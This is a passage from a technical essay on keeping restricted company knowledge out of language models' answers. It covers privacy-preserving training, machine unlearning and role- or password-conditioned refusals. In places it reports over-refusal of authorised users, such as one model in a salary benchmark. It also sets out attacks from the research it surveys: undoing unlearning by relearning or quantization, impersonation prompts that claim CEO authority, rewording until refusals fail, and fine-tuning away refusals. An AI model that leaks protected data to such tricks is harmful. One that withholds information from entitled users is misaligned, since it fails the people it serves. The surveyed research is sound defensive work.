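| DOMBA, using the minimum | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Perplexity here is measured on new text from compartments the user may read, and lower is better. DOMBA came close to the unprotected model on both datasets. The comparison with SUBMIX is a little unfair, since SUBMIX used only two trained models and the base model. The separate models may also have done badly because the base model was weak and had to learn a lot from a few hundred recipes or reviews.

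Segal and colleagues also planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each compartment. After training on all the film reviews, the unprotected model ranked the typical planted phrase above all but one in 270 million phrases of that length. With DOMBA, the phrase ranked in the top 18%. A model that had memorized nothing would rank it about halfway down on average, so the DOMBA model had still memorized something. The attack AUC of 0.62 on the reviews also shows that some information leaks.

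### Secrets in both halves

DOMBA works only if no secret appears in both halves of the data. If both models give "42" a relative probability of 50, their average is also 50 before rescaling. Compartments that share a secret therefore have to go in the same half. Segal and colleagues represent the compartments as points and draw a line between any two that share sensitive information. The firm can divide the compartments safely only if the points form at least two groups with no line from one group to another.

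They expect most organisations to meet this condition, because each organisation's documents cover many topics, but they haven't checked. This expectation seems optimistic for the organisations that care most about need-to-know. In the example firm, the personnel files might include a plan for Harlow's staff, and the engineering files a restricted assessment of its valves. All three compartments would then be connected, and no safe division would exist. An intelligence agency that uses one source's reports in many compartments has the same problem on a larger scale. Finding these links also requires someone to read across all the compartments.

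DOMBA also lacks DP's protection when a model is stolen, because anyone who copies the first model can run it without the second and ask it about Harlow.

### Is access control absolute?

Jayaraman and colleagues, who proposed the Activate, Merge and Union schemes, reject this approach. They argue that "access control is absolute", meaning a system either achieves it or doesn't, so a probabilistic method such as DP isn't satisfactory. Bhatt and colleagues object on practical grounds that ε often has to be large for the model to remain useful, and that protecting groups of related records degrades the model too much for real use.

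They are right that permission isn't a matter of degree. Chen has no right to even a small part of the acquisition files, and no security officer could say which ε corresponds to "no access". But a probabilistic guarantee can still be good enough. Encryption protects the same files, and an attacker's chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about 1 in $10^{38}$, which is too small to matter in practice. The problem with an ε of 30 is how much leakage it permits.

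"Absolute" separation also depends on correct labels. Training the engineering adapter with DP, at an ε of 1 per document, would limit what Chen could learn from one mislabelled memo and what a thief could extract about any single document from a stolen adapter. DP would then be a second layer of protection within a compartment, and the separation between compartments wouldn't depend on it.

Tiwari and colleagues take a middle position. They object that DP limits what every user gains from the protected data, and they cite accuracy losses of 1% to 40% for GPT-2 at an ε of 8, even when DP protects only single examples. But they grant that DP may suit a service with millions or billions of users, where each user is a separate domain. Training an adapter for every user would be far too expensive. The noise needed to hide one person among millions is small compared with everyone's combined contribution,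 and most of what the service wants to learn, such as common phrases, is not secret.

A limit on leakage has to cover all the data that contains a given secret. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that a whole community may share a secret, and that information doesn't necessarily become less sensitive when more people know it. Suppose an email service trains a model on a million mailboxes with an ε of 1 for each, and 200 employees of one company have discussed an unannounced merger by email. Each mailbox has the promised protection, but the limit for the merger is an ε of 200, which is much weaker.

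## The view that restricted knowledge can be removed afterwards

Differential privacy limits how much a model learns from each record during training. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data.

The most ordinary reason to remove knowledge from a trained model is that permissions change. When the firm reclassified the engineering memo about Harlow's valves, Ana and Chen could not use the shared model until the firm retrained it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lists revoked access among the main reasons for unlearning. Retraining a large model may cost more than removing one memo seems to justify.

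A more ambitious plan would use unlearning as the access control. The firm would train one model on all 160 documents and make three copies. An engineer would then remove the personnel and acquisition files from Chen's copy, the personnel files from Ben's, and the acquisition files from Ana's.

### Exact unlearning

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removal. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the model that results from training on data $D$, including the effects of chance, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be a procedure that removes a set of records $F$ from it. The removal is exact if

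$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same probability distribution as". In words: training on everything and then removing $F$ must give the same models, equally often, as training without $F$. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because every record keeps some small effect. Exact unlearning covers the weights as well as the answers, so it works against all three adversaries. If $F$ contains every file Chen may not read, even someone who steals his copy learns nothing from those files.

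The simplest exact method is to retrain from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to make this cheaper:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data a slice at a time and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. Answer queries by combining the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote.
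4. To remove a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

SISA, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, handled eight removals from a simple dataset of purchases 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 removals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

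SISA takes more compute when applied to language models. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) points out that each extra shard adds a model that must be trained and then run for every answer, and that the models' combined performance falls as their shards become more varied.

Random sharding also works better for removing single records than whole compartments. If the firm scattered its 50 acquisition files at random over 20 shards, about 18 of the shards would contain at least one of them, so removing the compartment would mean retraining nearly everything. The firm could avoid this by giving each compartment its own shard. It could also train adapters instead of whole models, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes as a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. Doing both would be almost the same as the design with one adapter per compartment, where the firm removes a compartment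 by deleting its adapter.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Most research on language models settles for approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights with a short extra round of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual objective:

$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(w) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

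The first term penalises the model for the information it still contains about the records to remove (the forget set). The second penalises it for getting worse on a sample of other text (the retain set), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

*Gradient ascent* reverses the sign of the ordinary training step, so a record $r$ changes the weights from $w$ to $w + \eta\, g(w, r)$ and its text becomes less probable. Like subtracting a record's correction afterwards, this does not undo the original training. It also has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get smaller. If it continues, the model eventually produces nonsense. Adding the retain term slows this damage, and the resulting method is called *gradient difference*.

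*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the push fade as it succeeds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts a method that trains chat models on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats the forget set as worse answers with no better ones to go with them. If $q$ is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the loss is

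$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + q^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ controls how soon the push fades. At the start $q$ is 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 2% of that strength once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before. The loss can't go below zero, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives as the reason for NPO's greater stability.

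*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal values instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge. Let $h(x)$ be the values at a chosen middle layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the same values in the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

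where $x_f$ comes from the forget set, $x_r$ from the retain set, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ a fixed size. When a question touches the removed subject, the layers above receive something close to noise. On other subjects they receive nearly what they did before.

Researchers compare these methods on shared benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a method has to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. *PrivUn* (2026) objects that all three test methods only against attackers who read a model's answers, not against attackers who alter the model.

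### What further training brings back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning deletes a fact or only makes it harder to reach. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $\theta$ the weights before removal, they require that the weights after removal carry no information about $Y$:

$$I(\mathcal{U}(\theta); Y) = 0$$

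If the offer for Harlow had been 43 million instead of 42 million, the weights after removal should look the same. This requirement is non-interference applied to the weights and to a single fact.

To test it, they took facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and removed five groups of them from Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four of the groups and asked about the fifth. Retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers, yet it recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy with every removal method they tried that left its other abilities largely intact. Facts learned in fine-tuning seemed harder to recover than facts from pretraining, which is mildly encouraging for a firm that adds its own files by fine-tuning.

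Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, extended this to long series of removals. They applied 100 removal requests one after another to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, using research abstracts and computer code as the material. Afterwards they briefly retrained the model on the removed text. With gradient ascent, accuracy changed as follows:

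| | Removed text | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After removal in small steps | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| The same model after relearning | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| After removal in large steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same model after relearning | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The small steps seemed to have ruined the model, but nearly everything came back, including the text the engineers had meant to keep. The large steps had a lasting effect only by destroying the model. NPO with small steps did less damage and was just as reversible.

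Retraining on the removed text is a test that favors the attacker, since someone who already has the acquisition files doesn't need to recover them. But in the main experiments, a tenth of that text was enough to restore the knowledge, and unrelated text also restored some of it, more slowly. Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the removed text to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised that only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the text to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and they did not try retraining on the removed text in that test.

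These results mainly concern an adversary who holds the model's weights or anyone who has permission to fine-tune it, and Chen is neither. But the firm may fine-tune his copy itself, perhaps to teach it a new report format. Ordinary fine-tuning restored much of the biology knowledge that Jin's group had suppressed with RMU in mixture-of-experts models. A routine update could therefore accidentally make suppressed secrets available to Chen.

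### Why rounding can undo removal

Before putting a model into service, engineers often *quantize* it, meaning they round its weights so that each takes up less memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues give the basic formula. For a block of weights and $N$ bits,

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

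Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. At 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to different numbers and some of the change survives.

Unlearning usually makes much smaller changes than this, because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that the changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the 4-bit step. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

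In the first large test, Zhang and colleagues applied unlearning methods with a retain term to the MUSE news articles and novels. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

Khan and Sohel repeated the experiment in *DurableUn* (May 2026), using seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained an adapter to make the model forget 400 of TOFU's questions, a tenth of the total, then simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits. Four methods had removed the facts at full precision, but accuracy on the removed questions rose after rounding for all four. It rose from 2.8% to 26.2% with gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% with gradient difference. The other three methods, including NPO and RMU, had removed hardly anything before rounding under the shared settings.

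Two details limit what a firm can conclude from this. The facts did not return when Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model before rounding. Their simulated 8-bit rounding may also have broken the models. After it, accuracy on the removed questions was zero for every method, from which they conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless. But three of the methods had left accuracy at about 60% before rounding, and harmless rounding should have kept it there.

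Rounding can cause a leak even if nobody attacks the model. If the firm tests Chen's copy at full precision and then rounds its weights to compress it for everyday use, he might get a removed fact by asking an ordinary question. Rounding therefore matters for all three adversaries, though the firm can catch the problem by testing the exact version it will run.

### Private details in the token scores

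Unlike news stories and novels, facts about people each have a single short answer. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights until the models could reproduce every detail, then used five methods to remove some of those details.

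The models usually stopped giving the right answers. After one form of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-weight model produced nonsense when asked for a removed postcode. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the removed postcode information by examining the model's scores for letters and digits. A method that trains the model to say it doesn't know appeared to have removed 82% of the information about years of birth, but only 3% after a similar inspection. NPO resisted inspection better, although a wider search still narrowed down the possible postcodes.

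The researchers could not recover the details from a model retrained without them, and its scores stayed near chance. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the recovered details were information unlearning had failed to remove, not lucky guesses. The postcode test covered only five people, so the 97% figure is imprecise. Rounding the weights alone recovered little in this study, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

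The adversary in this case needs detailed token scores, which anyone who holds the weights can get. Chen could get them only if his interface returned scores for all the relevant tokens, and many interfaces return just the few most probable ones.

### Methods built to last

Supporters of unlearning can reply that these failures are specific to particular methods. Sadhu and colleagues designed MANSU to survive rounding. It finds the parts of the network that produce the unwanted answers and confines its changes to about 3% of the weights. It then enlarges any change smaller than the 4-bit rounding step until the weight rounds to a different value. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was treated with MANSU, rounding it to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on hazardous biology questions by a further 4 points instead of raising it, and its general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.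 MANSU guarantees that the rounded weights differ from the original rounded weights, but that doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is gone.

*MASC*, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), also held up well under 4-bit rounding. On one MUSE measure of remaining knowledge, it scored 0.9 before and after rounding, while a variant of NPO went from 0 to 71. But a model retrained without the text scored 14, because some of the text is guessable. A score far below that is good for suppressing a book, but non-interference requires Chen's copy to match the retrained model. He could infer from an unusually low score that someone had removed something, much as a model's avoidance of a secret number revealed the number in Fairoze's experiments.

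Khan and Sohel's own remedy kept accuracy on the removed questions below 5% at every precision. But accuracy on the questions the model was meant to keep answering was also below 5%, compared with about 52% for gradient ascent.

Resistance to relearning has improved too. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, small changes to the weights undo the removal after standard NPO. One remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model so that the removal survives even the worst small change to the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found the method's benefits small and inconsistent. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports a stronger defence. After relearning from 60 examples, a model with this defence added to NPO answered 36% of hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 63% for NPO alone and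 25% for guessing.

Someone with stolen weights can train on more than sixty examples and try other settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known unlearning methods against this kind of attack, and none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some models appear to resist relearning only because unlearning has severely damaged them overall, which matches the large-step result in Xu and colleagues' table.

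The best reply is that Chen can't retrain the model. If the weights stay on a guarded server and he can only type questions, he can't use most of the recovery methods above, and suppressing a fact may be nearly as good as deleting it. Even so, prompting alone can recover some answers. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated search for revealing prompts on TOFU and recovered 60% of the removed answers from a model treated with one NPO variant, and about 8% from a model treated with gradient difference. Some removal methods therefore do hinder a user who can only ask questions, but the firm has to test to find out which ones, and a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

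### A different copy for each group

If the firm uses unlearning as its main access control, it has to remove far more than researchers usually attempt. Ana's copy must lose 31% of the training documents, Ben's 63% and Chen's 94%. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that unlearning quickly gets harder as more data is removed. They measured how well an unlearned model matches one never trained on the removed authors, using a scale where values near 0 mean that a statistical test can easily tell the two apart. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO scored 0.81 when removing 1% of TOFU, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. TULIP, which chooses where in the network to intervene for each question separately, scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72. It also withstood rounding and rephrased questions, but it scored only 0.16 at 10% on a 3-billion-weight model.

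An easier way to make Chen's copy is to fine-tune the public model on only the ten engineering files. This takes about a sixteenth of the work of fine-tuning it on all 160, and the result is exact. Perfect unlearning would, by definition, produce the same model. If an unlearned copy were more capable, it would have kept something from files Chen may not read. Unlearning can therefore save the firm money, but it can't give Chen any legitimate benefit from training on the other compartments.

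The savings shrink with every new combination of permissions, because each needs its own copy and tests. Engineers would also have to update the full model and repeat every removal when new documents arrive. An unlearning adapter would at least avoid storing many large copies. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one that an engineer can plug into a fixed model. *MLUBench* (2026) uses separate adapters for different removal requests, but leaves handling very large numbers of requests as an open problem.

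But if a server fails to attach an unlearning adapter, Chen gets a model with all the restricted knowledge, whereas a missing ordinary acquisition adapter only gives Ben a less useful answer. The administrator and any thief who copies the base weights also get the unrestricted model.

Keeping both the old and new copies of a model creates a further risk. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared models from before and after exact unlearning. With Phi-1.5, a small model, they could extract 10% of the removed MUSE passages word for word from the old copy alone and 22% by using both. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 38% and 44%. From the new copy alone, they could extract about 1% or less. If Ana kept a copy of her model, or its token scores, from before the firm reclassified a file, she could extract some of the file from that alone and more by also using the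 new copy.

Deleting records can also put the remaining ones at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain tasks, someone who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even if the system retrains perfectly each time. A firm can reduce this risk by not letting employees choose which records to remove.

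Removing a record for everyone is much easier. Nobody needs the knowledge any more, so the firm can destroy the old weights and run a single copy, and it can remove a little too much without depriving an authorised user. The approximation also only has to last until the next full training run, which can leave the record out. Until then, the firm could use approximate unlearning to make the reclassified valve memo harder to reach through the chat window, as long as only people allowed to read the memo can get the weights. Ben still needs the acquisition files, though, so the firm can't destroy every model trained on them.

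## The view that a model can be taught to check credentials

The firm has to keep the acquisition files in some model for Ben, so it might as well keep only one model. It would train that model on all 160 documents, tell it who is asking, and teach it to give Ben the price of Harlow but refuse Chen. This is the cheapest of the proposals because it needs no separate adapters or copies. The teaching can be as simple as writing a few sentences of instructions, or it can mean changing values inside the network as it runs.

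### The case for one model

Access lists apply to whole documents. If a 40-page valuation of Harlow includes five pages of ordinary valve tests, a retrieval system withholds all 40 pages from Chen. A model that followed the rules well could tell him about the tests and leave out the price. It might also recognise "a little over 40 million dollars" as the price, which a filter looking for "42" would miss. And it could answer Ben's questions that combine engineering and acquisitions, which separately trained adapters often do badly.

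*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument against simply filtering a single model's answers. Any answer may mix public and restricted knowledge, and the filter then has to block it, even if public knowledge alone would have been enough to answer the question.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the rules into the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. An administrator can change the rules in seconds.

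Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to divide a model's weights by permission. They tested whether models can be taught to check credentials instead, using three small models and 11,000 questions about an imaginary company with five departments. With each department's rules in the prompt, the violation rate was 1.8–3.3%. But attackers who pretended to have a different role got past the rules in 28–31% of attempts.

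Jayaraman and colleagues had worse results with a shorter prompt. They put a tag such as "use domain 1" on every training record and every query, and otherwise fine-tuned the model normally. They then tested the tags with membership inference. If the tags worked, an auditor who set the tag for one compartment should be able to tell that compartment's training records from another's. With separate adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, the best attack on each of five datasets had an AUC of at least 0.99. With tags, the best AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.57, so the model behaved almost identically whichever tag it received.

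They suspect the model ignored the tags because the tags differed by only one or two tokens, and they didn't try other wordings. Their training also seems to have included no examples of the model refusing a request with the wrong tag. The result therefore shows that a label alone isn't enough, but a longer prompt with explicit rules might do better.

### Training on roles

Role-conditioned fine-tuning adds the missing refusals. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two organisations with 20 roles each. They turned each question and answer into four training examples. In two, the model gives the answer, once to the lowest-ranking role allowed to see it and once to that role's manager. In the other two, it refuses, once to someone without permission and once to someone from outside the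 organisation.

Some models were trained to answer or refuse directly, and others only to classify requests as allowed or not. One dataset consisted of general questions that a clustering program sorted into roles, and the other of office questions written by GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows the range across models.

| | Wrongful disclosure | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answering directly, general questions | 24–34% | 17–23% |
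| Language model answering directly, office questions | 30–50% | 5–15% |
| Language model as classifier, general questions | 20–31% | 5–12% |
| Language model as classifier, office questions | 25–34% | 2–4% |

A "disclosure" here means the model answered when it should have refused, and many of the answers contained nothing secret. Even so, the pattern of errors is bad for need-to-know controls. The language-model classifiers rejected over 99% of requests from made-up outside roles, but only 66–80% of those from real colleagues without permission, which is the group Chen would fall into.

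False claims of authority also worked fairly often. One classifier rejected only 70% of requests that began with something like "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". Training on similar tricks raised the rejection rate to 87%.

The invented organisations also had a simple hierarchy in which managers inherited their subordinates' permissions. Ana and Ben don't fit that structure, because neither outranks the other. Almheiri and colleagues also leave open how to change roles after training. If the firm reclassified an engineering memo, it would probably have to retrain the model to refuse questions about it.

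### A secret key

In SudoLM, the model checks for a password instead of a role. An authorised user puts the password, a string of ten random tokens, in the system prompt. The SudoLM paper compares the password to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. SudoLM uses the same weights for every user, whereas LOCKET's key selects a separate adapter.

The training uses pairs of responses to each question, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). For a restricted question with the key, the preferred response is a full answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, they swap places. If $f$ is the model, $f_0$ a copy from before this training, and $x$ the whole input, including any key, the loss is

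$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f(y^+ \mid x)}{f_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f(y^- \mid x)}{f_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on patients' questions to doctors and on TOFU, the set of invented authors used in unlearning research. For TOFU, they first fine-tuned the models until they had memorized the facts, then restricted a tenth of the authors. This is close to the firm's situation. They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate the error rates:

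| | Medical, wrongful disclosure | TOFU, wrongful disclosure | TOFU, wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 11% | 4.7% |

None of the models wrongly refused a medical question. The TOFU disclosure rates are easy to miss because Llama 3's precision was 98.9%. That test had 4,000 questions the model should answer and only 400 it should refuse, so about 43 leaks hardly affect precision, even though they are 11% of the 400.

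SudoLM tests only one attack, which is guessing the key. The models were given ten wrong keys of each of three lengths and refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the TOFU results, where the same models answered some restricted questions without a key. Anyone is also unlikely to guess ten random tokens, and Chen would more plausibly reword his question or borrow a colleague's key. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so even Ana and Ben would need a more elaborate version.

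### Steering the model's internal values

Instead of training the model to follow permissions, Zhang's group changes its internal values while it runs. They noticed that when a model reads the same question under different permissions, the values in its middle layers form separate clusters. For each permission, they average these values over sample questions to get an *anchor*. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the model's values are from that user's anchor. If they are close, it lets the model answer, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, it shifts the values $h$ at each chosen layer to

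$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

where $c_p$ is the user's anchor and the $c_j$ are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6, so the first correction moves the values 60% of the way towards the permitted anchor. The second pushes them slightly away from the others.

This reduced violations to 0.5–0.9% and successful impersonation to 8–10%. The answers met the needs of authorised users 75–84% of the time, about as often as with rules in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't report wrongful refusals separately.

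They argue that steering copes better with paraphrase than written rules do, and that it allows partial answers. But they calculate the violation rate from how often restricted terms appear in the output, so the rate could miss a paraphrased secret. The models were also public ones that hadn't been trained on the imaginary company's records, so the test can't show whether steering would stop a model from revealing a price it had memorized. The method covers only single questions, and its designers expect trouble with overlapping permissions, which both Ana and Ben have.

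Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train the correction instead of calculating it from averages. They found that permissions mostly affect a few directions among the model's internal values. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a table $R$ that picks out such directions, and a small adjustment $\psi_k$ for each permission $k$. It then changes $h$ to

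$$h + \alpha R^{\mathsf T}\big(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\big)$$

and leaves the model's own weights alone. The training examples pair questions and documents with answers suited to each permission.

The test used about 16,000 hospital documents, four roles and four levels of access for each role. Between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed something the user wasn't allowed to see. Sun and colleagues include missing information in an overall score for answer quality, which was more than 18% higher than the best earlier method's. These results concern documents in the prompt, so they too provide little evidence about facts stored in the weights.

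### Longer conversations and several users

All these tests used single questions, but employees can keep asking. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that leading models fail multi-user access tests and do worse as conversations get longer. They gave 26 models a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and a list of people allowed to use it. Simulated employees then questioned each model for up to ten rounds. Some of them falsely claimed authorisation, applied pressure or played a role. The privacy score measures how well a model withheld information from people not on the list, and the utility score measures how well it served people on it.

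| | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed the people it was supposed to help. GLM-5.3 came closest to both preventing leaks and helping those people, so the trade-off may keep improving.

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and in 36% of its conversations at least one unauthorised person received some protected information. GPT-5.2 scored 100 throughout, but in over half of its conversations it failed to properly answer some authorised requests.

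GPT-5.2 lost that perfect score when Yang and colleagues removed every user except the attacker, and it leaked in 32% of conversations. They suggest that authorised users' requests had helped the model follow the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when it was alone with the attacker. *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants that hold one user's private information, found that every model leaked and that they leaked more in group conversations than one-to-one. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that passes in one setting will pass in the other.

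Rank can mislead a model as well. In a separate test of conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the most junior employee. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, although they stated in the prompt that job titles didn't matter. The other three models were unaffected. Need-to-know often requires a model to disregard seniority, since a director may have no right to a file that an analyst uses every day.

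Complicated rules cause further errors. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, OrgAccess, on which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules. The paper itself tests database queries, where an ordinary program can check whether a role may read each table and column. Such a program could also enforce the rules, so there is little reason to leave them to a language model.

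### A boundary made of habit

Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still hold the restricted knowledge because Ben needs it. SudoLM's training has to leave the price of Harlow in the weights so that anyone with the key can get it. The training can only make the model more likely to refuse when the key is missing.

An administrator with a copy of the weights can therefore claim to be Ben, add the key or switch off the steering. Someone without the key could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, much as researchers used fine-tuning to recover novels that chat models had stopped reproducing.

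Chen has only the chat window, but he can keep rewording his question until one version gets past the refusal.

Even if he never succeeds, the design doesn't satisfy non-interference. The acquisition files shaped the weights that produce his answers, and nothing guarantees that the files' influence disappears when the prompt contains his name.

### A second layer

Defenders can accept all this and still want the model to check permissions, as long as something else enforces the main boundary. Sun and colleagues present PERMIT as an addition to data controls. Yang and colleagues call for authorisation checks outside the model and a record of where information came from.

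A second layer could catch mistakes that access lists can't. If the price of Harlow ends up in a design memo, retrieval and separate adapters would both let Chen see it, but a model might recognise it as sensitive and leave it out. It might also warn Ana before she sends Ben a draft containing someone's salary.

An unreliable check is much more useful in this position. If it failed one time in ten and were the only barrier, it would expose about 15 of the 150 documents closed to Chen. If separate adapters already kept most of those documents from him, the check would only have to block the few that someone had mislabelled.

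The firm would have to write the instructions carefully, because a model told to protect a particular number can reveal it by avoiding it. The firm would also have to measure how often the extra check refuses Ben. A model as cautious as GPT-5.6 Sol in the salary test might withhold so much from him that he went back to opening the files himself.

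## Whether knowledge crosses a boundary without being copied

Access lists, retrieval filters and separate adapters all restrict documents. If they work, nothing in the acquisition files affects what Chen gets. But the firm is trying to protect a fact, its plan to buy Harlow, and Chen may learn that fact without any acquisition file reaching him. The engineering files may repeat or imply it. A model trained on the acquisition files may also have written some of the text that Chen's model trains on.

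### The aggregation problem

Items that are harmless one at a time can reveal a secret when someone puts them together. Security officers call this the aggregation problem. Under Executive Order 13526, a US agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. Lawyers call similar reasoning the mosaic theory, and agencies have used it to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for harmless-looking documents. In a 2005 article, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted the theory's basic logic but warned that agencies were applying it in ways nobody could disprove, since almost any document could be part of some mosaic.

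Database designers met the same problem in the 1970s. Suppose a personnel database never shows one person's salary but does give totals for groups. Chen asks for the combined pay of all ten valve engineers, then for that of the nine hired before this year. The database answers both questions, and the difference is the newest engineer's salary. Designers tried refusing questions about small groups, adding noise to the totals, and recording each user's questions so that the system could refuse any that would reveal a salary when combined with earlier answers. Such a record helps less with a trained model, because training combines the material before anyone asks a question.

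### What Chen can work out

Suppose management suddenly orders Chen's team to document every interface between the firm's controllers and one rival's valves, and the rival is Harlow. Until then, Chen thought there was a 2% chance that the firm would buy Harlow. He thinks such an order would have a 60% chance of arriving if the firm were planning a takeover and a 3% chance otherwise, since a customer's request could also explain it. By Bayes' rule, his new odds are

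$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.60}{0.03} \approx 0.41$$

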